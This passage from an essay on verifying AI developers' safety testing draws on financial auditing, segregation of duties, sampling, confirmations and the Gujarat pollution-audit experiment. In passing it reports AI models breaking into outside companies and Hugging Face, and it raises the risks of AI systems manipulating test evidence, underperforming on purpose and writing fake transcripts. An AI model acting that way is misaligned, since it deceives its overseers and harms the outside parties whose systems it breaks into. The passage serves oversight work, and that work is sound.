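The records keeper should therefore hold no other duty, and neither should the person who approves the release. The other four duties need at least two people, because whoever runs the tests must not judge the results. Four people are enough if one plans and runs the tests, another keeps the records, a third judges the results and signs, and a fourth approves the release. A large developer would have teams in some of these roles, but the same limits would apply to each person's permissions.

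The ban on the same person judging the results and approving the release is the hardest to defend, since nobody can responsibly approve a release without forming a view of the results. In practice, someone else writes down a judgment of the results before the approver decides. The approver may disagree with that judgment, but a verifier can then see the disagreement and ask about it.

AI agents make the grid harder to apply. If the same model writes the test software, summarises the logs and drafts the assessment, three employees may each sign for a separate duty while relying on one system's work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this as a serious problem once AI can automate research, and recommends that developers across the industry then consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. A developer could reduce the risk by giving agents separate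 accounts and permissions, as it would for staff, and by never letting the model under test write to its own records. Separate accounts would not help much if copies of the same model shared the same faults.

### What the developers' own rules provide

According to Constantin, most of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI is rewriting dates from December 2023. The company was still applying it on 1 September 2026, when it classified Astra under the framework in *Path to Astra*.

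The Safety Advisory Group only advises and the company's leadership decides, so the framework separates judging the results from approving the release, as the grid requires. According to OpenAI, the group can also ask for more evaluation or stronger protections. However, the separation is weakened because the group's members are company leaders who work under the people they advise. In an update before the 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) also wrote that the group evaluates thresholds as well as risk levels. If the same people help set a threshold and then judge whether a model has crossed it, a verifier needs a dated record of the threshold.

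The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team concerns the division of work by subject rather than by duty. A spokesperson told Constantin that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin objected that no single team now held "the whole picture". A biology lead who plans, runs and judges the biology tests still holds all three duties, even if colleagues do the same for other risks.

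Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, points to a concession the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When making safety and security decisions, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule is valuable, but the directors still depend on others to tell them what the tests found.

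Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer both make the safety judgment and approve the release, two duties that, under the grid, should be separate. The officer also proposes changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it and receives reports of violations. An officer who misread a rule could approve a release based on that misreading and later receive the complaint about it.

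The policy has several safeguards against this. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff can report breaches anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the officer, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the available recipients must be a board member. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final Risk Report, so many people could notice errors. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. However, most of these checks happen after the decision, and the report may come out months after a model's release. OpenAI's rule is better at separating judgment from release.

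The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which has since been revised, named three councils that could review and approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, was also to review periodically how the company carried out the framework. If that council had approved a response, it would partly be checking its own work.

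These published rules mostly cover judging and approving. Anthropic's governance commitments don't assign anyone outside the testing teams to keep the run logs, and the descriptions of OpenAI's advisory group and Google DeepMind's councils leave unclear whether those companies do. The companies may have such arrangements internally. As one of its measures for models that can automate research, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Central logs would help a verifier a good deal if the people whose work they record could not edit them.

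### Three lines and internal audit

The idea came into AI governance from corporate risk management, where many companies use the "three lines" model. The first line is the teams whose work creates a risk and who manage it day to day. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge those teams. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

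Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023). Schuett argued that it would help companies find risks that nobody was responsible for, manage risks more effectively, and help their boards oversee managers. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett focused on the third line and argued that internal auditors could find risk practices that weren't working, give the board a more accurate view of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett admitted that this might not be enough, but thought developers should start with established practice instead of inventing their own.

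In a release, the people who run the tests belong to the first line, and the people who judge the results would normally belong to the second. Internal auditors should hold none of the six duties. Their job is to check that the duties are actually separated, for example by comparing the list of people who can edit the log server with the list of people who run tests. They can do this throughout the year, and they know the company's systems better than an outsider does.

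But internal auditors are usually employees. The *Audit Committee Guide* from the law firm Wachtell Lipton (Lipton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the board's audit committee have the final say over who becomes the senior internal auditor, take part in that person's performance reviews, and examine their pay. The guide is about financial reporting, but the advice also applies to safety testing, because an auditor whose bonus depends on the head of research will find it harder to report that the research team lost its logs.

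Anthropic promises to review regularly how it implements its policy, but the promise does not specify who will conduct the review or whether they will report to the board. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine developers' safety decisions as well as their models, using governance records and interviews with staff. Such auditors could check for themselves how duties are divided, rather than relying on the company's organisation chart.

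### Collusion, override, small teams and lost expertise

Segregation of duties fails if the people holding the duties collude. Clark and Wilson acknowledged this and suggested assigning people to steps at random, so that conspirators can't count on working together. Rotation also helps, because each newcomer would have to join the scheme.

Staff at an AI developer may leave safety testing incomplete without colluding. If everyone wants the model released on schedule, a tester may skip a rerun and the reviewer may choose not to ask about it. Assigning testers and reviewers at random would do little about this, since they all have the same deadline. Better remedies are a records keeper with no part in the launch and a way for staff to report problems outside their own team.

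Senior managers may not need a willing accomplice to get around segregation of duties, because they can order a subordinate to change a record or have someone change the permissions. Auditors call this management override. Rittenberg cites a study of the US regulator's enforcement actions over fraudulent reporting from 1987 to 1997, which found that the chief executive was involved in about 72% of cases. A system designed only to control junior staff would therefore miss many of the serious cases. The figure covers only frauds that the regulator pursued, so it doesn't measure how often chief executives commit fraud.

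Rittenberg concluded that dividing duties among subordinates is useful even if the boss can overrule them all. The managers in the study could carry out their frauds because the controls beneath them were weak as well. An executive who has to get past four people and an append-only log will find it harder to hide an override, and any of the four may object. At a developer, the records keeper should be able to go directly to the board, and the log should record every override with a name and a reason. Outside auditors add some protection, but Brundage and colleagues think that audits able to rule out serious deception by a company are not yet feasible.

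Managers can also weaken a control without overriding it. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, which requires about 20% more computing. Because monitoring adds this much computing, the people who pay for it should not be the only ones deciding which models need monitoring.

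Small teams can't always divide the work. In the study that Rittenberg cites, 78% of the enforcement actions were against companies with revenue below $100 million. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many companies were that small, but it gives little reason to exempt small companies. Rittenberg advises them to use compensating controls, such as closer monitoring, independent review, outsourcing or temporary staff. A developer with three safety researchers could have an outside firm keep its logs. It could also use dynamic separation, in which each researcher runs the tests for one model and judges the results for another. Many compensating controls detect problems instead of preventing them, so a small developer should complete those checks before launch.

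Separating testers from builders can also make the tests worse. The engineers who trained a model often know which prompts and tools will draw out its abilities. A tester who has never worked with it may get a low score and mistake that for evidence that the model is safe. Some of Anthropic's evaluations in 2024 lacked basic prompting techniques, which shows how easily testers can leave out something important. The remedy is to keep decisions and records out of the builders' control while letting builders and testers talk to each other. Builders can suggest prompts, sit in on the tests and dispute the results, as long as they can't change the plan, delete a run or decide whether the model passed. If a builder's suggestion raises a dangerous-capability score from 0.40 to 0.65, the log should include both scores and who suggested the change.

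## Confirming completion from records

Once a developer has stored its records where the testers can't alter them, a verifier can use them to check whether the testing took place. Financial auditors do similar work, examining events after they happen and getting much of their evidence from the company they are checking. They have developed rules for this over a long time, and most of those rules carry over to AI. The rules used here come mainly from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

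### What managers assert

When managers publish accounts, they make implicit claims, such as that the recorded sales happened. Auditors call these claims assertions. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, groups them into five categories, including occurrence and completeness. A student guide from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains that the international standard lists accuracy and cut-off separately. Occurrence, completeness, accuracy and cut-off are the most useful assertions for safety testing, and they overlap with the seven claims contained in "testing is complete".

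| Assertion | In a company's accounts | In a report on safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Every recorded sale happened and belongs to this company | Staff ran every reported test, on this model |
| Completeness | No sale is missing | No planned test or repeated run is missing |
| Accuracy | The amounts are right | The scores match the raw answers |
| Cut-off | Each sale is in the right year | Staff finished the work before the release decision |

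Auditors separate the assertions because each needs its own check. To check accuracy, an auditor redoes the sums on an invoice, and a verifier would rescore the raw answers. To check cut-off, an auditor notes the last goods to arrive and leave before the year ends, then checks that the matching invoices are recorded in the right year. Example AI approved its release on 6 March, so a verifier would look at the last few test runs before that date and the first few after it, and check that none of the scores the decision supposedly relied on came from the later runs.

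### Which end to start from

Occurrence and completeness are easy to confuse because an auditor tests both by matching one list against another. The tests differ in which list the auditor starts with.

To test occurrence, ACCA has auditors pick sales from the ledger and look for the invoice, dispatch note and customer order behind each one. An invented sale will usually lack them. To test completeness, auditors pick customer orders and follow them forward to the ledger, because a sale that nobody recorded can't turn up in a sample drawn from the ledger, however large.

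A verifier can find tests missing from a system card only by starting from another source, such as the test plan. Suppose plan P-3 lists 40 tests, but Example AI's staff ran only 39 and the system card reports 39 results. A verifier who checks the reported results against the logs will find a log for every result and may conclude that testing is complete. Checking each test in the plan would reveal that one has no log or result. Starting from the card is still worthwhile because it would expose a made-up test.

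Comparing the card with the plan can also miss omitted runs. If staff ran the jailbreak test three times and reported only the best score, the two would still match, because the plan has one entry for that test and the card has one result. To find the other two runs, the verifier has to start from a record that the testers don't write, such as the list of jobs on the company's computers. It should also look where an omitted run might be misfiled. Auditors search the repairs account for new machines wrongly entered as repairs. Similarly, a verifier could search for jobs labelled "debugging" that loaded the jailbreak prompts.

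### How many tests to check

If a verifier can't check every planned test, it can check a random sample and calculate the risk of missing a gap. Let N be the number of tests in the plan, D the number that staff did not do, and n the number the verifier picks. The chance that the verifier sees no gap is:

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) means the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction is the number of possible samples, and the top is the number of samples that contain only completed tests. With five tests, one of them unfinished, and a sample of two, there are ten possible samples. Six of them leave out the unfinished test, so the verifier has a 60% chance of not detecting it.

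For a plan of 200 tests, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Tests not done | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 27 |
| 10 | 51 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 2 | 155 |
| 1 | 190 |

If 10 of the 200 tests are missing, a sample of 50 has a 5.2% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 51 has a 4.9% chance. If only one is missing, the chance that a sample of n tests doesn't include it is (200 − n)/200, so the verifier has to check 190 tests to get the chance down to 5%.

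A clean sample of 51 is therefore good evidence that fewer than 10 tests are missing, but weak evidence that none are. An auditor of a large company can often accept that uncertainty because one lost invoice rarely changes the accounts much, but a single missing safety test may be the only one that covers a severe risk such as nerve agents.

The verifier should therefore check every critical test and sample the rest. PCAOB similarly gives three situations in which auditors might examine every item: there are only a few large items, the risk is significant and other ways of selecting items would not give enough evidence, or a computer can do the checking. If 30 of the 200 tests are critical, the verifier could check all 30 and a random 43 of the other 170, for 73 checks in total. If 10 of the 170 were missing, the random sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The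 verifier could not infer anything about the 170 from a clean result on the 30 critical tests, because it did not choose those 30 at random.

A short program can compare every test number in a plan with the job logs, so that check does not need sampling. Sampling is more useful for slow work such as reading transcripts. If 1% of 10,000 transcripts are faulty, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty transcript.

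These figures hold only if the verifier picks the sample itself, after the developer has closed the records. A developer that knew in advance which 51 tests the verifier would check could make sure it had done those.

### When the record exists but the work does not

The formula also assumes that a skipped test leaves a visible gap, which it did not at Boeing. On 29 April 2024, Scott Stocker, who led the company's 787 programme, told employees that several people had skipped a required test and recorded it as completed. The test confirms that the join between the wings and the body of the aircraft is adequately bonded and grounded. A worker had noticed something irregular and told a manager, as Johnson (2024) reported in *Boeing faces new FAA probe*. On 6 May the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, said it was investigating whether Boeing had completed the inspections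 and whether employees had falsified records.

Boeing said its engineers had found no immediate risk to flight safety. The FAA told NPR (2024) that the company was reinspecting every 787 still in production and had to make a plan for the aircraft already in service.

Checking the list of required tests against the completion records, or the records against the list, would not have revealed the skipped tests, because the people who skipped them had also written an entry for each one. A verifier needs evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as readings that a meter stores automatically.

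Auditors therefore give more weight to some sources than to others. Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. A company's own records are more trustworthy if its controls over them work, so a verifier should find out how the developer divides duties among its staff before relying on its logs. More evidence from a poor source doesn't make up for its poor quality, so fifty boxes ticked by the same tester are hardly better evidence than one.

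When a company gives its auditor an electronic document that it received from outsiders, the PCAOB also requires the auditor to understand how the company received and stored it. The auditor must then test either whether the company changed the document or the controls that would prevent changes. AI developers often hold reports from outside testers, and a verifier will likewise need to know whether the developer changed them. The easiest solution is to ask the tester for another copy.

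### Why a signed statement is not enough

Auditors ask managers to put their claims in a letter. Under AS 2805, the PCAOB standard on these letters, the chief executive and chief financial officer normally sign it. They state, among other things, that they have given the auditor all the financial records and that they know of no unrecorded transactions. The letter counts as evidence, but it is "not a substitute" for the auditor's own checks.

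A chief executive who has knowingly published false accounts will probably sign a false letter too, and an honest one relies on what staff have reported. Before the worker at Boeing spoke up, a senior manager could have signed in good faith that every required test was complete.

The letter is still useful because it makes clear who is responsible for which claim. It may also be the best available evidence of something that only managers know, such as whether they intend to close part of the business. And it gives the auditor definite statements to compare with the other evidence. If that evidence contradicts one statement, the auditor has to consider whether to trust the others.

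If managers refuse to sign, the auditor can't give a clean opinion and will ordinarily give no opinion or withdraw. Even if they sign a statement about something important, the auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one if they block a necessary check on it. The same rule would suit AI. If Example AI refused to show its run logs but offered a signed assurance from its head of safety, the verifier should report that it could not confirm that the tests took place.

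### Asking the outside party directly

A confirmation is a written answer that an auditor gets directly from someone outside the company, such as a bank or a customer. In September 2023, the PCAOB replaced its standard on confirmations, partly because businesses now communicate differently (PCAOB, 2023). The new standard, *AS 2310*, applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

Under this standard, the auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request and receives the reply. If the reply goes to the company instead, the auditor has to ask the sender to resend it. The auditor also checks that the address is right and considers whether the other party has a motive to mislead. An online service may carry the messages unless the company being audited could override the service's controls.

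An auditor can ask a bank to confirm that a balance is €5 million, or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. The blank form may produce better evidence because the bank has to look up the figure, but fewer recipients may answer.

Some confirmation requests ask the recipient to reply only if they disagree with the stated figure. Silence could mean that the figure is correct, that nobody opened the letter, or that the recipient didn't want to get involved. The PCAOB therefore doesn't accept such requests as sufficient evidence on their own. If a request requires an answer and the auditor receives none, or only a spoken one, the auditor has to follow up and then look for other evidence.

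The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows why auditors insist on these details. In June 2020 it filed for insolvency and disclosed that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did "not exist". Wirecard had claimed to hold up to €1 billion at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. People with first-hand knowledge told the Financial Times that Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not check this directly with the bank between 2016 and 2018, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly held the money for the company.

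Fortune (2020) reported that Wirecard said in 2019 that it had moved the balances to the Philippines, and that EY said it had seen statements from accounts there. PYMNTS reported that the two Philippine banks Wirecard named said the money had never entered the country.

EY had evidence from outside Wirecard, but it came from a separate trustee firm rather than the bank, and it proved unreliable. In March 2016 one of the trustee's directors made a statement that almost exposed the truth about the accounts. Wirecard's managers rushed to explain it, and the director then confirmed to EY that he held the cash, according to The Irish Times (2023). A Singapore court later convicted a director of the trustee firm on 13 counts of falsifying accounts, involving nearly €1.1 billion, as reported in Singapore Law Watch's *Prosecution calls for up to 10 years jail for Sporean*.

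EY has pointed to Singapore's bank secrecy laws, which may have made it harder to get an answer, but a bank's silence would have been a reason to look further. Under the current US standard, which did not govern Wirecard's audits, an auditor who got no reply might view the account on the bank's own secure website. Martin Wambach, who investigated the audits for the German parliament, found that EY had also missed signs of fraud and relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

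Sending a request directly doesn't help if it goes to the wrong place. In an earlier fraud at Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, the auditors sent a confirmation request to an address the company had given them, but it belonged to one of Parmalat's lawyers, according to Fortune.

An AI developer's nearest equivalents to a bank are the outside laboratories that test its models and the cloud companies that rent it computers. A verifier could ask a laboratory which tests it ran for Example AI, on which build, on which dates and with what results. This would produce better evidence than asking the laboratory whether it agrees with a paragraph from the system card. A confidentiality agreement may prevent the laboratory from answering, so developers should write an exception for verifiers into their contracts.

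### What an AI developer can record

Much AI testing runs on computers, which can record the work as it happens. These records can give a verifier better evidence than a tick on an inspection form, provided the developer sets up the recording before testing starts.

A check for missing tests is worthless if staff can delete a test from the plan afterwards, so the plan must be fixed first. The developer can do this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same string. Example AI could send the fingerprint of plan P-3 to an outside registry on 10 January without revealing the plan. In March, the verifier would calculate the fingerprint of the plan it was given and compare it with the registered one. If they matched, the plan existed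 in exactly that form on 10 January.

Example AI could cheat by registering six plans and showing the verifier whichever fitted the results. The registry should therefore list every plan filed for each model, and the verifier should ask to see the list.

The software that assigns work to a developer's computers can log who started each job, when it ran, how much computing it used and which files it loaded. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to see data on how a company allocates its computing. With the job logs, a verifier can check whether each test ran and whether the job was large enough. Suppose the plan calls for ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, and each attempt takes about six minutes. The full test would need about 200 hours of running time. If the log shows 20 hours, staff probably made only one attempt at each task.

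If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company can confirm the usage independently. If it owns them, the job logs are internal evidence, and their value depends on who can edit them. Some tests hardly appear in these logs. For a laboratory study with volunteers, the verifier would need dated notebooks, room bookings and records of payments to participants.

Fingerprints can also show whether the developer tested the model it released. The verifier compares the fingerprint of the file each test loaded with that of the file on the live system. It should calculate the second fingerprint itself, because a list supplied by the developer could be wrong. The fingerprints also need to cover the safeguards and settings. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were the same model with different safeguards, so a fingerprint of the weights alone might be the same for both. A developer may also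 compress a model so that it costs less to run, which changes the fingerprint completely even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. The verifier then needs a record of how the developer made the compressed file from the original, and some evidence that the two behave alike.

Raw transcripts let a verifier recalculate the scores. For example, anyone with the transcripts could work out both of OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra on the biology test where the result depended on how refusals were treated. Reading a sample can also reveal faults that don't show up in a score. A model may do badly on a dangerous task because its web browser crashed on every attempt, which would make the low score falsely reassuring. Language models can write convincing fake transcripts, so the verifier should compare the transcripts' times and lengths with the job logs.

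The verifier can also rerun some of the tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how the Forum's members use outside assessors for this. Assessors sometimes repeat a whole set of tests, but more often they repeat only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, which is often difficult to get. Reruns often uncover mistakes in the original test software or show that a small change in the prompt alters the result, and they can catch errors that a review of the written method would miss because the errors appear only when the test runs.

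Two honestly conducted runs can also give different scores, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score will typically vary by about five points from one run to the next. A first score of 60 and a second of 54 would be unremarkable, but a second score of 35 would need explaining. The verifier should decide how large a difference matters before starting the rerun, so that nobody can dispute the limit afterwards. A successful rerun supports the reported score, but it doesn't show when the developer first ran the test. The dates in the logs are better evidence that the developer ran it before approving the release.

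Finally, the verifier should talk to the testers, preferably one at a time and without their managers. The PCAOB does not accept interviews with a company's staff as sufficient evidence by themselves, but interviews can show a verifier where to look. A tester might mention a test that the team dropped before anyone wrote the plan, which comparing the plan with the logs would not reveal. Boeing learned of its skipped inspections because a worker spoke up. Watching a test in progress is also useful, although testers may work more carefully when observed, and the verifier sees only that session.

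Brundage and colleagues propose grading AI audits partly by how much the auditors must rely on what the company tells them. At the first of their four levels, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditors depend on the company for much of their information. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

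### Attestable audits

Developers don't like handing over their models, and testers don't like handing over their questions, since a developer could train a model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to run a test without either side seeing the other's material. They use a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what happens inside. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software the enclave has loaded, using a secret key that nobody can extract. The procedure works as follows:

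1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test software and the questions.
2. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer first makes a compressed copy inside another enclave. The hardware signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the original and the copy.
3. The enclave for the test starts from software that anyone can inspect, and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs a statement covering the software and the key.
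4. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
5. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. The hardware signs a statement linking that result to the fingerprints of the model, the test software and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. Users later send their prompts to a model in an enclave, which checks the model's fingerprint against the log and stops if it doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement connecting it to the model and its test result.

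Anyone who trusts the hardware can conclude that this test, with these questions, gave this result on this model. That is strong evidence of occurrence and accuracy, and a dated entry in the log would help with cut-off. Step 6 also covers the version, because a user can check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. The procedure also guards against honest mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results or releasing the wrong build.

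Schnabl and colleagues built a small-scale working prototype. They ran three standard benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, and the enclave was about 110 times slower. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors. The team expected that enclaves on graphics chips could cut the overhead to a factor of about five. In 2025, however, such enclaves could not spread one model across several chips, which the largest models require.

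Testing a compressed model can also understate what the full model can do. The compressed model got 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions right, while the uncompressed one, running on a graphics chip, got 58.9%, partly because it had room for longer prompts. On a test of a dangerous ability, the compressed model might stay below the threshold when the full model would cross it. The signed statement shows that the compressed file came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable.

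Users also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave, for example by interrupting the processor at chosen moments or tampering with how it addresses memory. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would make a false result less likely. But it would put the model and the test questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any enclave could leak them.

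Even with perfect hardware, the signature would not show whether the questions were good or whether the model was deliberately underperforming. A red-teaming exercise in which experts spend days probing a model doesn't fit easily into a fixed program with one overall score, and a laboratory study doesn't fit at all. A signature on one test also doesn't show whether another is missing. Example AI could run 39 of its 40 planned tests in enclaves and skip the last. All 39 signatures would be valid, and the verifier would find the gap only by checking them against the plan.

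## Who chooses and pays the verifier

A verifier that discovers Example AI skipped one of its 40 tests has to report it, even though the report may delay a launch, embarrass the people who hired the verifier and lead them not to renew its contract. A verifier has independence of incentive if it neither gains from a favourable finding nor loses from an unfavourable one. Few verifiers fully meet this definition, since even a civil servant may hope to work for a developer one day. The practical aim is to keep what a verifier could gain or lose small and out of the developer's control.

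Auditors also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. A verifier is independent in fact if its own interests do not affect its conclusions, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect that they do. Suppose the lead verifier's sister works at Example AI. He may write an honest report, but a reader who learns about the sister can't tell whether he did. Another verifier may have nothing to disclose but hope for a job there. Readers can't see motives, so they must rely on rules about appearance, such as bans on owning the developer's shares.

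### When honesty pays

Suppose a verifier knows that a developer's testing was incomplete and is considering confirming it anyway. Let B be what the verifier gains by pleasing the client, and q the chance that someone later finds the confirmation to be false. If that happens, the verifier pays a penalty F and loses future business worth L. Lying brings in B for certain and costs q(F + L) on average, so honesty pays at least as well when:

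q(F + L) ≥ B

If a verifier gains $2 million by lying (B) and loses $10 million if caught (F + L), the chance of discovery (q) must be at least 20% to remove the average gain from lying. If the real chance is only 5%, the verifier gains $1.5 million on average by lying. A regulator could remove that average gain by raising F + L to $40 million, cutting B to $500,000, or making discovery four times as likely.

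| Reform | Term it moves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the verifier | Lowers B | Pleasing the developer does not win the next contract |
| The verifier gets a fixed fee from a common fund | Lowers B | The developer cannot pay more for a better report |
| Verifiers may not sell the developer other services | Lowers B | No consulting work is at stake |
| Staff must wait before taking a job at the developer | Lowers B | The reward comes later and is less certain |
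| A second body re-checks some reports without warning | Raises q | A false confirmation may turn up within weeks |
| Employees can safely report skipped tests | Raises q | More people can expose the lie |
| Verifiers pay fines, or lose a bonus for accuracy | Raises F | Each false report costs more |
| A regulator can withdraw the verifier's licence | Raises L | One false report can end all its work |

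A non-profit verifier with 20 staff cannot pay a $40 million fine, so raising the fine (F) above the value of its assets adds no deterrence. Threatening to revoke its licence is more effective, unless there are so few verifiers that the regulator needs all of them.

In AI, q is probably low at present. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic discovered this months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If a developer can overlook break-ins by its own models for months, an outsider is unlikely to discover a skipped test by chance.

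### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant chose and paid. The auditors visited three times a year, took readings and reported to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors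 were probably not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits, most of them textile factories. The researchers placed 233 at random in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. They made four changes for the first group:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
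2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

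Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants in the old system, without telling auditors in advance. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

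False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the reformed system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. The improvement was incomplete, because auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

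About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few very high readings in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

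Accurate audits changed behaviour where a bad result had serious consequences. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

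Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses. The sample was too small to test each one alone. The bonuses may have helped, since reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when they began. But that comparison is over time, not between randomly chosen groups, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could explain the rise.

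The parts also probably depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. Without re-checks, an auditor who gets a higher fee can keep the extra money without doing more work. If the regulator assigns auditors at random but the fee doesn't cover the readings, auditors will still skip them. The researchers also warned that re-checkers might collude with auditors over a longer period.

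Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed cost. Although the plant still pays, it can't choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued rules that provide for random assignment of auditors and bar those with family or financial ties to the company. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause lets auditors do audits assigned by the company. Debadityo Sinha, who leads climate and ecosystems work at the Indian think tank Vidhi Legal, warned in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) that the agency overseeing the auditors could itself become "pliant to industry or government pressures" unless it stays independent.

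### Hidden rewards

A flat fee removes the reward for leniency only if the person under inspection has no other way to provide one. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyzes what happens when that person does. In its example, a worker makes parts, a supervisor tests a sample of them, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If the owner can observe every payment between the worker and the supervisor, the owner can simply pay the supervisor the same wage whatever they report, which leaves them no reason to lie.

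But the worker may be able to reward the supervisor secretly. If a bad report would cost the worker $1,000, he can offer the supervisor $400 to hide the faults, and both gain. In Tirole's most extreme case, the owner can't get any information from the supervisor at any price, and would do better not to hire one. The owner does better if some later result reveals the quality of the parts, because the supervisor's pay can then depend on it. The re-checks in Gujarat served this purpose.

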